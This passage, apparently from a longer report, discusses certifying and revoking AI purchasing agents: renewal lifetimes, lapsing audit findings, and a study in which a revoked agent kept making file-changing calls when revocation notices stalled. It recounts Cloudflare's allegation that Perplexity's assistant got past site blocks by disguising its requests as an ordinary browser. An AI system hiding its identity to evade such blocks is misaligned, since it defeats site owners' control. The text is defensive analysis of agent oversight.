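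Reports of harm could lead to earlier revocation if certifiers take them seriously. On the web, anyone can report a problem with a certificate, and the certificate authority (CA) that issued it must investigate and send a preliminary answer within 24 hours. If the CA obtains evidence that the certificate was misused, it has up to five days to revoke it. But the CA/Browser Forum advises CAs to give more weight to a law enforcement official who reports illegal activity than to a customer who never received the goods. This is sensible for a CA, which does not certify that a shop is honest. A laboratory that certifies an agent's conduct should give much more weight to customers' complaints, which may be the only sign that the agent has begun to misbehave.

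A single complaint shouldn't end a certificate, because the complaint may be false. The laboratory could suspend the certificate for a few days while it asks company X for its records, and then withdraw or restore it. Company X can stop its own agent from paying as soon as it suspects a leak, without waiting for the laboratory's decision.

### Renewal without a new test

Sharif's draft suggests certificate lifetimes of 1 to 24 hours for agents with a single task, 7 to 30 days for agents that last a session, and 90 to 365 days for permanent ones. His sample certificate for Samsung's procurement bot is valid for a year.

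AIUC's certificates also last a year, but its quarterly retests limit the age of the evidence behind them. Sharif's certificate lifetimes limit only the age of the signature, and he recommends that platforms renew certificates automatically. Under his scheme, an agent could receive a new certificate every hour for a year without anyone checking it again after the first.

Short lifetimes are still useful in that case. A thief who copied the agent's key would lose access within hours if the platform noticed the theft before the next renewal or kept a separate secret for requesting renewals. The certifier could also compare the configuration hash at each renewal and refuse to renew if it had changed. Once somebody discovered the agent was leaking, the certifier could stop renewing without having to notify every supplier.

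But renewal doesn't detect the leak, because an agent can start leaking while its key and configuration stay the same, and so pass every automatic check. The short lifetime might even mislead the supplier, who could easily assume that somebody examined the agent this morning because the certificate was issued this morning.

The web limits the age of domain checks separately from the lifetime of certificates, which suggests a remedy. An agent's certificate could show the date of the last test as well as its own expiry date, and the scheme could forbid renewal once the test was, say, 90 days old. The supplier would then know the maximum age of the evidence, which is the age limit for tests plus the lifetime of the certificate.

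The laboratory could also run a small test before each renewal. With a weekly certificate and 100 new simulated purchases each time, it would run 5,200 a year, slightly more than in the original test. If the agent's leak rate jumped to 5%, the chance of at least one leak in the next sample would be

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

If the rate rose only to 0.3%, the chance would be 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. Weekly samples would therefore catch a serious change quickly and a small one more slowly, though still far sooner than without testing. They would also give a dishonest maker 52 chances a year to study how the laboratory tests.

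### Findings that lapse automatically

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding of an AI audit is valid, and that a finding lapse automatically if an important condition fails. They argue that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting models and software and people change how they use them. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews, and software would continuously monitor for changes in configuration and behaviour. Auditors would examine slower-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals.

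The laboratory's certificate for the purchasing agent already contains most of the necessary conditions:

- The agent is version 3.2, and runs model M with the listed tools and instructions. Company X's vault can check this against the hash before every payment.
- Company X's orders resemble those the laboratory replayed. Software could count how many go to new suppliers, and end the certificate if the share rises from 5% to 20%.
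- The agent leaks in fewer than 0.3% of ordinary orders. The certificate could lapse after three confirmed leaks in one month.
- The annex covers the common kinds of attack. A person has to judge when a newly discovered trick has become common enough to matter.

With conditions like these, the laboratory and its customer agree on the grounds for withdrawal before any dispute arises. DigiCert's staff could not tell exceptional cases from ordinary ones during a crisis, and a laboratory would probably have the same trouble with a customer whose business was about to stop.

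Choosing how strict to make the conditions is the hard part. If any change to any tool ends the certificate, the agent may need new tests almost constantly, and company X will be tempted to look for a certifier with looser terms. If the conditions are vague, nothing will clearly violate them. Somebody also has to monitor each condition and have a reason to report a violation. The vault can do this impartially for the hash, but the count of confirmed leaks depends on company X and the agent's maker, and the maker has an incentive not to confirm any.

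### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare revoked a form of certification because of an agent's behavior. It removed Perplexity, whose AI service answers questions with information from the web, from its list of verified bots. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that the service could still read their websites after they disallowed it in robots.txt, the file that gives a site's instructions to automated visitors, and blocked its declared crawlers.

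*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare tested the complaint that Perplexity was crawling sites that had forbidden it. Cloudflare set up sites on new domains that no search engine had indexed, forbade all automated visitors and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their contents. When the sites blocked the declared crawlers, Cloudflare saw requests that appeared to come from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, sent from addresses Perplexity had not listed. It estimated that there were 3 to 6 million such requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler read the instructions and stopped crawling.

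Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) rejects both the principle and the numbers in Cloudflare's criticism. It argues that Perplexity's assistant is not a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user's question requires it and does not store the page or train on it. It points out that Google also lets such requests override robots.txt. In a passage that TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes, Perplexity says that Cloudflare confused it with BrowserBase, an outside browser service that Perplexity says it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity also complains that Cloudflare concealed its methods and declined to answer questions.

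The point about BrowserBase could explain a large error in the daily totals, but not how the contents of the hidden test pages got into Perplexity's answers, which the company did not address in its reply. The argument about user requests is stronger, since reasonable people disagree about whether instructions for crawlers should bind an assistant that opens one page for one person. But the site owners had also blocked Perplexity by name, and getting past that block under a different name seems hard to reconcile with honest identification.

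Cloudflare could test this conduct easily by setting a trap on its own websites. It could also enforce the withdrawal immediately, because it runs both the list and the network that uses it. But the withdrawal affected only the declared program. The disguised requests had never relied on verified status, so Cloudflare had to write separate rules to recognise and block them. Cloudflare also made the accusation, ruled on it and sold the blocking tools, and Perplexity had no independent body to appeal to.

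Since then Cloudflare has moved towards continuous checks. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published in October, announces a system that checks whether verified bots keep following robots.txt and slow down when a website asks them to. Bots that fail to do so will drop to lower "trust bands", and each customer will choose the lowest band it accepts, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*. Cloudflare had not set a date. The bands would let Cloudflare respond to a minor fault without removing a bot, though a website owner may find it harder to know what a middle band means.

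### Orders already under way

An agent may be halfway through a job when its certificate is withdrawn. By then, several programs may have checked its permission and stored the result. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when a withdrawal has to reach many gateways, the programs that stand between an agent and its tools. They divide the process into six stages:

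1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It puts a signed notice in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks the notice and stores it permanently.
5. Every gateway starts to refuse the agent, and confirms that it has.
6. None of the forbidden actions takes effect during a stated period.

In the main experiment, eight gateways guarded a file store and a database, and two receivers each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The researchers withdrew an agent's permission and then replayed 225 actions that would each write a file or a row of data. With all connections working, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the issuer had good reason to think the revocation had taken effect, but the four gateways allowed all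 112 actions they received. Thirty repetitions on each of two separate sets of machines gave the same result.

The figure of 112 follows from how Liu and colleagues divided the actions between the gateways, so it does not indicate how often such faults happen. It does show that the first four stages can succeed completely while half the system still carries out a revoked agent's instructions. The records from those stages cannot reveal the problem, because they are identical whether or not the last connection works.

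The researchers also withdrew a live AI agent's permission just after its first tool call, in ten tasks that they ran twice. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice got stuck at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed files or data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a revocation is complete only when every known gateway has confirmed it and an independent check has found no forbidden effects. Company X could have its vault, its ordering system and its suppliers each confirm a revocation. But no protocol can deliver a notice to a gateway that is cut off, so each gateway should also let stored permissions expire after a few minutes unless it can renew them, although a short network failure would then stop some legitimate orders.

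These experiments concern actions that begin after the withdrawal, but a withdrawal can also arrive when an action is already under way. Suppose the agent orders $400 worth of toner at 10:00, the supplier ships it at 10:05, the withdrawal arrives at 10:07 and payment is due at 10:10. If the vault blocks the payment, the supplier has lost its toner through no fault of its own. Sharif's kill switch, which halts everything the agent is doing, would have the same result. Company X could prevent this by having the vault set the money aside when the supplier accepts the order. A later withdrawal would then block new orders but not cancel that one.

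However, some orders placed before the withdrawal should not stand, depending on the reason for it. If the laboratory withdrew the certificate because the agent leaks card numbers too often, the toner order is still good and the supplier should be paid. But if a thief has had the agent's key since Monday, company X may never have wanted any of the orders placed since then. The notice should therefore state the reason for the withdrawal and the time from which it applies, so that the supplier can hold back Tuesday's parcels and still send last week's.
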